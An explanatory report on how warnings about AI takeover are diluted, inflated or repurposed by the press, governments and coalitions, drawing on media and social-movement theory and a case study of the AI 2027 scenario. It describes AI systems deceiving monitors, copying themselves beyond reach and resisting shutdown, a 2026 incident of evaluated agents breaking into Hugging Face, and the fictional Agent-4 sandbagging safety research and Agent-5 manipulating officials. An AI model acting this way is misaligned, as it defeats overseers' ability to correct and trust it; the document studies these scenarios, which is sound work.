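# How warnings about AI takeover change when the press, governments and campaign coalitions adopt them

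## What a takeover warning claims, and the ways a retelling can change it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting power over humans against human wishes. Computer scientists and philosophers have written about the possibility for decades, mostly for one another. Since 2023, journalists, ministers, company executives and campaigners have repeated their warnings to far larger audiences, and the warnings have changed in the retelling. Some versions leave out the cause, and others add a date or attach a different remedy. Readers need to know what the original warnings claimed before they can judge these changes.

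Researchers usually put the claim in the form of a threat model, an account of what would cause a harm, by what route, and with what result. Computer-security specialists use the same term, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* lists four questions they ask, including "What can go wrong?" Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides an AI threat model into two parts. A development model describes how people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, by which Shah means very powerful AI), and a risk model describes how AGI would then lead to catastrophe. A summary that keeps only the risk model gives readers no way to check whether anyone is building the kind of system it describes.

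### The standard scenario

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments requested after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, discusses loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This is a broader concept than takeover. The discussion covers only severe cases, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Such a case requires three conditions: the systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must have a propensity to use their capabilities that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity.

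A company builds a system that can carry out long plans without supervision, tell a test from real use, mislead the people who monitor it, and copy itself to other machines. Bengio and colleagues define these abilities by a system's observable behavior, so the scenario does not require the system to be conscious.

The system's goals differ from what people intended. Researchers call this misalignment. Sometimes the developers have rewarded an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. In other cases the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

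Next the system gathers resources and access. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning. Whatever its final goal, a system will get further towards it by continuing to run, holding more resources and keeping the goal unchanged. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. How much a system can gather also depends on where people deploy it. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

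Finally, people notice that something is wrong and try to shut the system down or change its goals. They fail because it has hidden its actions, runs on machines they cannot reach, or blocks the attempt. In the version Swoboda and colleagues describe, the system has by then repeatedly improved its own abilities until it reached superintelligence, meaning that it far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Loss of control becomes takeover if the loss is lasting and the systems hold the power that people used to hold.

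An AI takeover could end in human extinction, but extinction is not part of the definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even an irreversible situation may leave humanity alive but marginal. The broader term "existential risk" covers both outcomes, since it means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned the scenario into an argument with six premises, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reproduces. By 2070, Carlsmith holds,

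1. it will be possible and affordable to build powerful systems that act on goals;
2. people will have strong incentives to build them;
3. aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
4. some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways;
5. the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power;
6. that outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

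Carlsmith makes each of the six premises conditional on those before it, so the probability that all six are true is the product of their conditional probabilities. For example, someone who gave each premise 80 per cent would give all six together about 26 per cent. A retelling that keeps only one vivid premise and its probability can therefore make takeover seem much more likely than the full argument does, even if it quotes everyone accurately.

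### How far experts dispute it

Critics have disputed nearly every premise on that list. Thorstad challenges the third and fourth, which rely on instrumental convergence. He observes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Defenders of the argument have to show that AI systems would seek power so single-mindedly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds that neither the usual informal argument nor a leading mathematical theorem shows this. He also reports that a language model, asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This evidence is less convincing, because a system trying to deceive its developers would give the same answer.

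The experimental evidence is also unsettled. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside an artificial test, and the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. The verdict is restrained given its source, since Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are more sceptical, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers in *AI going rogue?* They found many bold claims with little support and called the plausibility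 of the whole idea "highly contested".

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly found that the risk factors for loss of control had come together in a real system, according to the UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. People stopped the incident, so it is evidence about the early steps of a takeover and much less about the irreversible last one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two are not independent sources. It still seems fair to conclude, as Rose Hadshar did in 2023 (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple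 Risk of an AI Race*, 2026), that it is "hard to be extremely confident" that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none.

### Takeover and other harms from AI

The term "AI risk" covers several quite different harms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts them into four kinds by what drives the harm. In misuse, a person means harm and the AI system helps, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system acts against its developers' intent and, in a loose sense, knows it. A mistake involves no ill intent. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and systems interact and no single one of them is at fault.

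Takeover belongs under misalignment. Bengio and colleagues classify job losses as a systemic risk, separately from loss of control. The first edition of their report covered bias, but they left it out of the second because they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

These threats can be hard to separate. Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. The second half of the dilemma in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) is that an AGI that reliably obeyed its few owners could give them unparalleled power, in which case humans would be the ones taking over. People may also hand over decisions bit by bit until they cannot take them back, which Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control and treat separately. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, proposed giving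 up the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Anyone comparing texts still needs that distinction because the remedies differ. For example, vetting users keeps a hacker away from a dangerous model but does nothing about a model with unintended goals.

### Six questions and five kinds of change

Six questions are enough to compare a retelling with the original warning: what acts, by what route, how severe the result is, how likely it is, when it would happen, and what remedy the author proposes. Bengio and colleagues answer the first three. They describe general-purpose AI systems that evade oversight and block attempts to regain control, with a result that some experts think could be as bad as human extinction. They report only that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly", and they give no date. They describe possible safeguards but make no policy recommendations. A journalist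 who attributes a percentage, a year or a demand for a ban to them has added it.

An invented claim that answers all six questions makes the kinds of change easier to see:

> By 2035 an AI system with a goal its developers did not intend could copy itself to outside servers and leave people permanently unable to shut it down. The chance is about 5 per cent, and companies should not release such a system until independent testers have checked it for this ability.

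| Kind of change | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | A retelling that makes the claim vaguer or milder than the original | "An expert has called for more attention to the reliability of future AI." |
| Inflation | A retelling that makes the claim more certain, more dramatic or more imminent | "AI will escape human control by 2035, expert warns." |
| Substitution | A retelling that keeps the alarm or the vocabulary but replaces the threat or the remedy | "Expert fears loss of control over AI as criminals use it to empty bank accounts." |
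| Repurposing | The use of the claim to support an aim that its author did not have | "Since AI could escape human control by 2035, the government should pay our company to build it before foreign rivals do." |
| Translation | A restatement in another institution's terms that keeps the core of the claim | "A developer shall not release a model that copies itself to outside servers without authorisation in an independent test." |

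One sentence can belong to two kinds. The company's plea for money also drops the 5 per cent, which inflates the warning a little. The legal sentence omits the date and the probability, which are unnecessary in a rule. It counts as translation only if the core of the claim is an AI's ability to copy itself out of reach, and careful readers could disagree about whether it is.

Real cases are harder because specialists have not agreed on their terms. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of loss of control in the AI literature. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A regulator can assess that, but the wording does not address whether people could regain control later, which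 the *International AI Safety Report* treats as central.

### Evidence of a change, and of its cause

Showing that a retelling changed a warning requires comparing it with the original text, not with another summary. In the UN press release, AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance". In the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue". Compared with the press release, the newspaper's version is inflated, because it replaces a tentative observation with an instruction. But the release itself summarizes the panel's brief. If the brief has the stronger wording, the press office diluted it and the newspaper reported it accurately.

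Showing that the broader audience caused the change takes more evidence. The new wording has to appear after the new audience does. Drafts are better evidence than timing, since they show what the text contained before an editor, a minister or a coalition partner saw it. Testimony from the people who made the change is the most direct evidence of motive, though they may prefer a flattering account. Without such evidence, other explanations remain possible. For instance, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and the 2026 edition replaced that phrase with the one about regaining control being extremely costly or impossible. Both editions served governments, so a new audience is a poor explanation for the revision.

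A retelling can differ from the original warning without being wrong, and the original can itself be outdated or vague. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". A reporter who quoted this in September without mentioning the Hugging Face breach would have misled readers, even though the quotation was accurate. Vagueness can also start with the experts. Swoboda and colleagues found that Bengio, in a 2023 article, seemed to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and that critics of the takeover scenario were just as loose. A newspaper that uses those terms interchangeably has not made the warning any less precise.

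Some critics would welcome a retelling that replaces the rogue AI system with corporate power. Bareis and colleagues want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to the way companies and institutions embed AI in society now. By that standard, the swap corrects a framing that was too narrow from the start. This report calls the swap "substitution" whether or not it improves the warning.

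### Who has carried the warning

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* traces the idea of AI takeover to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, although the machines in the novel never take control. Alan Turing later cited the novel, and he, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised the concern in the early decades of computing. Specialists developed its modern form in papers on instrumental convergence by Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012), and in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

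Much of the later discussion took place on online forums. In one post, *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), DeepMind's safety team compared existing threat models and found that many shared the same basic structure, in which flawed training leads to a misaligned system that seeks power. The team explicitly set aside how likely a catastrophe was and asked which route would be most likely if one did happen, a condition that readers of a specialist forum could be expected to notice.

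In 2023, amid the excitement over ChatGPT, two open letters took the argument to the general press. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety issued a statement on extinction. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that the statement made its case "without explicitly referring to loss of control". Governments took up the warnings within months. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament that September, and the Bletchley Park summit met in November. California's governor rejected one bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, but a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 53, lists loss of control among the incidents that developers must report.

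In 2026 the warning entered mass politics. The Korea Times reported in September (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that fears had intensified as employees of major AI companies resigned with warnings about threats to human life, and that the Hugging Face breach had caused broad alarm. Bengio told the news agency AFP that the world needed guardrails like those for nuclear arms. Days later, the UN panel released its brief as world leaders gathered in New York. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was due to address the Security Council that week.

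## Theories of why a message changes as more groups take it up

Several older theories explain why a message changes as more people repeat it, even when nobody sets out to distort it. They come from work on other subjects, such as toxic waste and the war in Nicaragua. They differ on whether the change happens in a writer's choice of material, in the search for allies, in newsroom habits, or in people's readiness to go along with their neighbours.

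### What a frame leaves out

People who retell a message have to leave some of it out. A frame is a selection of some aspects of an issue that suggests its cause, importance and remedy. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that a writer can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a treatment. His example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war. Reporters presented a civil war abroad as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and offered American support for the other side as the solution.

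The writer selects some aspects of the subject, then makes them salient (noticeable or memorable, in Entman's usage) by repeating them, placing them prominently or tying them to familiar symbols. Readers who know little else about the subject reason from those aspects. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. When the experimenters said the certain programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When they said 400 people would die under it, 22 per cent did.

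Omissions can matter as much as emphasis. Entman notes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered two responses to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions with war probably later. Leading politicians did not argue for negotiation, so journalists did not consider it newsworthy, and it won few supporters. Readers still saw a real argument between two camps. Similarly, a newspaper could report a fair debate between strict and light regulation of AI companies without mentioning the option of not building superintelligence.

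Entman's theory does not predict which parts of a warning a newspaper or a ministry will drop. He also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove readers adopted it, because they bring their own ideas.

### How campaigners recruit allies

One reason to drop or add something is to win supporters. David Snow and three fellow sociologists studied this in *Frame Alignment Processes* (1986), which the reading list for the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Soc 924* calls the first and most influential article on the subject. Organisers, on their account, work to make a movement's goals fit the interests and beliefs of the people they hope to attract. They can do so in four ways, here with invented examples from AI:

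- Bridging connects a movement with people who already share its view but have no link to it. Campaigners write to computer scientists who already fear a takeover.
- Amplification strengthens a value or belief that people already hold. Campaigners remind parents that nobody may experiment on their children without permission, and say that AI companies are doing so.
- Extension enlarges the movement's programme to take in concerns that were incidental to it. A campaign against superintelligence adds a demand to protect jobs.
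- Transformation replaces the way people understand the subject. Campaigners persuade an audience that thinks of AI as office software to think of it as a possible adversary.

Bridging can leave the warning unchanged, but extension is riskier for the original claim. Organisers start by adding a concern, such as jobs, alongside takeover. If jobs bring in ten times as many members, organisers have good reason to talk mostly about jobs. The result would be what the previous section called substitution, even though each step was an honest attempt to find common ground.

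Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, found that frames resonated more with protest participants when they concerned everyday life than when they were abstract, technical or distant. Frames that blamed a specific person or organisation also resonated more than those that blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. A misaligned goal inside a future AI system is an intangible cause, so campaigners who followed this finding would blame a company instead. But the participants had already turned out to protest, and people who stayed at home may respond differently. There was even less evidence in the theory's first decade. Benford (1997), who co-wrote the 1986 article, said the time was ripe for systematic empirical studies of how movements frame their causes.

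### Vague wording and the arithmetic of coalitions

Organisations that issue a joint statement have to agree on its wording, whereas individuals can join a movement without agreeing to a text. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that clarity is a poor standard for judging what people in organisations say to one another, because they have several, often conflicting, goals. He said that deliberate vagueness, which he called strategic ambiguity, promotes "unified diversity", in which people act together under the same wording while understanding it differently. He added that it makes organisational change easier, reinforces listeners' existing opinions of the speaker, and protects people in privileged positions.

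An example with five invented groups shows why a coalition would need it. The groups want to sign a statement about AI, and each one accepts or rejects each of six propositions. The table lists the groups from left to right in the order they join.

| Proposition | Researchers | Unions | Churches | Security officials | Parents' groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI system could take lasting power from humans | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
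| 2. It could do so within ten years | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3. Governments should halt the training of more powerful systems | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4. A public agency should test such systems before release | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5. Companies should pay for harm their systems cause | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. Employers should not replace workers with AI without their consent | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
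| Accepted by every member so far | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 5 |

As each group joins, the coalition drops the part of the warning that the group disputes. The unions doubt the predicted date. The churches do not believe that a machine can hold power, so the takeover claim goes when they join. Security officials think a halt would let rival states get ahead, and parents' groups expect companies to advertise an official test as proof that a product is safe for children. The coalition is left with a demand for compensation that is not specific to AI and would suit a campaign about defective cars equally well.

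The groups in this example accept 21 of the 30 combinations of group and proposition, or 70 per cent, and no group rejects unusually many. If every group had an independent 70 per cent chance of accepting each proposition, the expected number that all five accept would be 6 × 0.7⁵, or about one. A new member can shrink the shared set but never enlarge it. The order in which groups join affects when the takeover claim disappears, but not the final set. Real coalitions should lose propositions more slowly, since groups tend to approach partners who already agree with them.

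If the first proposition is replaced with "People must keep control of AI," all five groups can sign it. Researchers take it to mean that people can shut a system down, and unions that managers, not software, decide on dismissals. Churches take it to mean that moral decisions stay with persons. Security officials think of the military chain of command, and parents think of their children's phones. The statement dilutes the researchers' claim because it leaves out how a takeover would happen, how severe and how likely it would be, and when it would occur. A reporter who remembers the researchers' earlier warnings might then inflate the diluted version by writing that churches and parents fear an AI takeover.

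The coalition can also use frame extension, printing all six propositions and letting each group tolerate the ones it dislikes. This keeps the takeover claim precise but places it among several threats that have little to do with it.

Studies of organisations suggest that vagueness brings people together on unequal terms. *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests* (Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw, 2010) examines an organisation with an ambiguous strategic goal. Its members took four rhetorical positions and interpreted the goal differently depending on whether they were pressing their own interests or accommodating wider ones. Annette Markham's 1996 case study of a small design company, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication*, raised the possibility that employees cannot use the freedom their managers' vague instructions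 appear to offer, because the managers still hold the power. In a campaign coalition, the members who speak to the press or draft the bill would have a similar advantage over those who only signed.

### Reporters' habits

A campaign's wording reaches most people through journalists, who follow working rules of their own. In 1990, Bennett's *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* proposed that leading news organisations "index" the range of voices they publish to the range of views in mainstream government debate. Reporters deciding whom to quote look to prominent officials who can affect the outcome. When those officials disagree, news organisations also quote outside critics who hold similar views. When they agree, the critics are left out, whatever the public thinks. Bennett notes that outsiders sometimes get coverage when no official shares their view, but usually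 through protests or lawbreaking, which make them look bad.

He tested the idea on *New York Times* coverage of American aid to the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. His coders went through 2,148 news articles and editorials published between January 1983 and October 1986. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from American officials and government bodies, and only 139 from other domestic voices. In the spring of 1986 the White House ran a campaign accusing vulnerable members of Congress of being soft on communism, and opposition in the House collapsed. Opposition on the newspaper's opinion pages also fell, although polls showed that an average of almost 60 per cent of the public opposed the policy. Across 17 periods, the correlation between congressional and editorial opposition was 0.63 on one measure and 0.76 on another.

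One weakness of Bennett's test is that he measured opposition in Congress by what the *Times* reported, so his measure was not independent of the newspaper he was judging. The political scientists John Zaller and Dennis Chiu found wider support for indexing in coverage of 42 foreign-policy crises between 1945 and 1999. According to Duck of Minerva's *Government's Little Helper*, they attributed docile reporting partly to indexing and partly to reporters' preference for sources who can best predict events. In AI, the people who know what is coming next mostly run the companies, so executives would have a large influence on how the press words a warning, even when no politician is interested.

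Bennett expected indexing to be strongest in coverage of military affairs, foreign affairs, trade and economic policy. He expected it to be weaker where officials are in disarray. Press coverage of takeover warnings should therefore depend more on official opinion once governments treat AI as a matter of national rivalry.

Another newsroom rule is balance, which means giving both sides of a dispute a hearing. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They concluded that balance had helped popular discussion drift away from scientific discussion, which they called "failed discursive translation". ScienceBlog quoted Maxwell Boykoff as saying that equal time for opposing views had significantly downplayed scientists' understanding of the human role in warming. Readers who see one expert on each side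 will naturally assume that experts are evenly divided.

Critics have raised two objections that bear on AI. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cited surveys in which the American public strongly accepted the scientific consensus despite years of balanced coverage, so skewed reporting does not necessarily distort what people believe. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that the study failed to separate the scientific findings from the question of what governments should do about them. Experts can agree on the science and still legitimately disagree about policy.

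Experts disagree about the danger of AI takeover, so quoting a sceptic next to Yoshua Bengio may represent the field accurately. To show that balanced coverage has diluted a takeover warning, a critic would need an estimate of how expert opinion divides on the exact claim in that warning.

### Security language and stretched words

Governments also change a warning by treating its subject as a security matter. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, calls this process securitisation. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, and asks for emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. This declaration is a "securitising move", and the issue becomes a security issue only if the audience accepts it. The theory leaves aside whether the danger is real, and Buzan, Wæver and de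 Wilde generally preferred to bring issues back into ordinary politics.

By this definition, a takeover warning that demands extraordinary measures is already a securitising move, because it declares a threat to humanity's survival. A ministry is likely to change what is said to be under threat. Officials whose job is to protect a country will tend to ask what AI could do to that country, which draws attention to hostile states and criminals. Fear for the nation rather than for humanity may also reverse the remedy, from slowing AI development in every state to speeding it up at home. A possible example is the British government's decision in 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

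The meaning of a term can also change without an official decision. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam traced how psychologists had widened their concepts of harm, including trauma, bullying and addiction. These concepts spread outwards to new kinds of case, as when "bullying" came to include online messages, and downwards to milder cases. Haslam did not think all of this widening was a mistake, because a wider concept can draw attention to neglected harm. "Loss of control" could spread downwards if people applied it to a chatbot that ignores one instruction, and outwards if they applied it to a government that depends on a foreign supplier's software.

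Concept creep is easy to confuse with frame extension. A campaign that adds protection from job losses to its demands has extended its frame without changing what "takeover" means. Concept creep occurs when people begin to call the job losses themselves an "AI takeover".

### When people believe because others do

The theories so far concern writers, organisers and officials, but Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) starts with the audience. People tend to judge an event as more likely when examples come to mind easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. An availability cascade begins when a striking event leads some people to voice a belief. Others find the belief more plausible as they keep hearing it, and they repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still.

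Two motives drive the process. In an informational cascade, people take others' apparent beliefs as evidence. Kuran and Sunstein imagine that Ames says a waste dump is dangerous. Barr had doubts but believes it because Ames does, Cotton gives way after learning that they both believe it, and so on until Entin concludes that all his friends cannot be wrong. Five people now believe the dump is dangerous, and their only evidence is whatever Ames knew. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others expect because they want approval. An official who considers a chemical spill harmless may still make speeches full of concern, in case the public later decides that it was serious.

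A cascade requires that most people have little reliable information of their own and that they differ in how readily they respond to others. If everyone changed their mind at the same moment on receiving the same news, Kuran and Sunstein would not call it a cascade, because each person would have shifted independently. Agreement reached through a cascade can be fragile because little information supports it. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start cascades that favour their own agenda, and they find such people in business and government as well as among activists.

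A belief that spreads through a cascade can still be true, and Kuran and Sunstein say that campaigns to start cascades often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, likewise argues that the reach of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a possible cascade, was no evidence that he was more credible than those who had resigned before him. Cascades can also stay within a small group, such as activists with a shared aim. An online forum of AI researchers is also such a group, so a sceptic could argue that the original warning gained its following through a cascade there. Dismissal of the warning can spread in the same way.

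### Predictions for AI warnings

| Theory | What it predicts for AI warnings | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Readers favour the remedy that fits the version of the warning they saw | Readers of very different versions name the same cause and remedy |
| Frame alignment | Campaigners change their wording towards the concerns of the allies they are courting | The wording stays the same as allies join, or changed before anyone courted them |
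| Strategic ambiguity | Joint statements get vaguer as more varied groups sign, and signatories explain them differently | A varied coalition signs a precise claim and its members explain it the same way |
| Indexing | Leading outlets take takeover seriously when officials argue about it and lose interest when they stop | Sympathetic coverage grows while officials ignore the subject |
| Balance | Reporters pair each warning with a dismissal, however experts divide | The share of sceptics in the news follows the share among experts |
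| Securitisation | Officials present the nation as the thing under threat and seek exceptional powers | Officials keep the threat to humanity and rely on ordinary law |
| Concept creep | Over several years people apply "loss of control" to milder and different events | The range of events stays the same |
| Availability cascade | Endorsements multiply after a vivid event, with little new information, and run ahead of private belief | People change their minds independently after weighing the same evidence |

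Some of these predictions conflict. Balance dilutes a warning because journalists keep quoting sceptics, whereas a cascade inflates it by silencing doubters. Measuring the proportion of articles that quote a sceptic before and after an event such as the Hugging Face breach would help to distinguish the two. Under indexing, journalists wait for officials, but in a cascade officials may be following a public mood that they do not share. The dates of speeches and articles can show who moved first, though only private testimony could show whether an official meant what he or she said.

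Ketelaars finds that specific blame attracts protesters, while Eisenberg values vagueness. They seem to give campaigners opposite advice, but both could be right about different texts. A coalition might publish a vague joint statement and then march with placards that name a company's chief executive. If the joint statements turn out to be as pointed as the placards, Eisenberg's idea of strategic ambiguity explains these coalitions poorly.

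Eisenberg and Haslam would explain vague wording differently, and this disagreement is the hardest to settle. Suppose a statement about "control of AI" means one thing to researchers and another to unions. Eisenberg would see a useful ambiguity, which the drafters may have chosen knowingly and could remove by writing a more exact sentence. Haslam's theory suggests that the phrase may be acquiring a new meaning, a change that no drafter can reverse. The text alone can't settle the question because it would look the same in both cases. Earlier drafts would show whether someone removed a precise claim to gain signatures, and several years of ordinary usage would show whether people could still use the phrase in its precise sense.

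## A close comparison: the AI 2027 scenario and the news reports about it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes the arrival of superhuman AI month by month. Unlike most takeover warnings, it contains dates and numbers that a newspaper could get wrong. The authors published updates as their forecasts changed, and in January 2026 they listed the errors they had found in news reports, so we can compare what they believed with what newspapers reported.

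Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. His 2021 forecast of the next five years correctly predicted several things, including American export controls on AI chips. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had worked in AI policy and safety research, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

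### The scenario and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. In March 2027 its Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain has trained Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and can check its honesty only in narrow areas, so it develops goals that differ from the company's written rules. Agent-4 deliberately underperforms on safety research that might expose it, and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

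Testers then find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as though it had been putting some of its ability into doing them badly. A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind.

The story splits at that decision. In the "slowdown" ending, as summarized in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, and humans stay in control.

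In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to officials and generals. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have regained control. Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the leading Chinese AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. After an arms race, the two governments accept the AIs' peace plan and replace both systems with a joint successor, which inherits the AIs' goals. Its factories spread across the planet until people are in the way. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

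AI 2027 offered no remedy. It described its aim as accurate prediction and warned that even the slowdown ending was not a recommendation, so reporters who mentioned no remedy had not omitted one from the scenario.

*AI 2027* also acknowledges uncertainty in several places. It describes its scenario as "one of many possible futures" and compares the task of writing it to predicting the course of a third world war. The authors considered their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. During 2027 the fictional AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing every human at every task. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, which means it could take about five years instead of one.

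Alexander was blunter when he announced the scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected things to move so fast. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which roughly means that the team saw a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

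### Mode, median and model output

Most of the reporting errors come from confusing different summaries of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster holds these invented beliefs about when some AI milestone will arrive:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 82% |
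| After 2035 | 18% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50 per cent chance of having arrived, which here falls in 2029. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is skewed: the milestone could arrive decades from now but not before today. This forecaster could honestly put 2027 in a title while thinking there was a 75 per cent chance that the milestone would come later. If she published her mode one year and her median the next, a reader would think she had moved the date two years later, when she had not changed her mind.

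A computer model can produce a third number. For example, a model might have two stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so entering the median for both gives a total of 4. But the nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and the median of those is 7. Running a model once with every input at its median can therefore give a quite different answer from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

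Forecasters may then adjust the model's answer because they think the model leaves something out. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the result their all-things-considered forecast, and it is the best guide to what each of them believes.

### What the newspapers got wrong

At the end of December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model, with a website on which visitors could change the inputs. News stories about a postponed doomsday followed in January. On 27 January the authors replied with AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which sorts the errors by kind and names the outlets:

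| Error, according to AI Futures Project | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident about 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with the new model's output at median inputs | Guardian, Independent, Daily Mirror, Washington Post |
| Comparing the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median | Washington Post |
| Presenting the website's default dates, which used Lifland's inputs, as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Daily Mirror, Washington Post |

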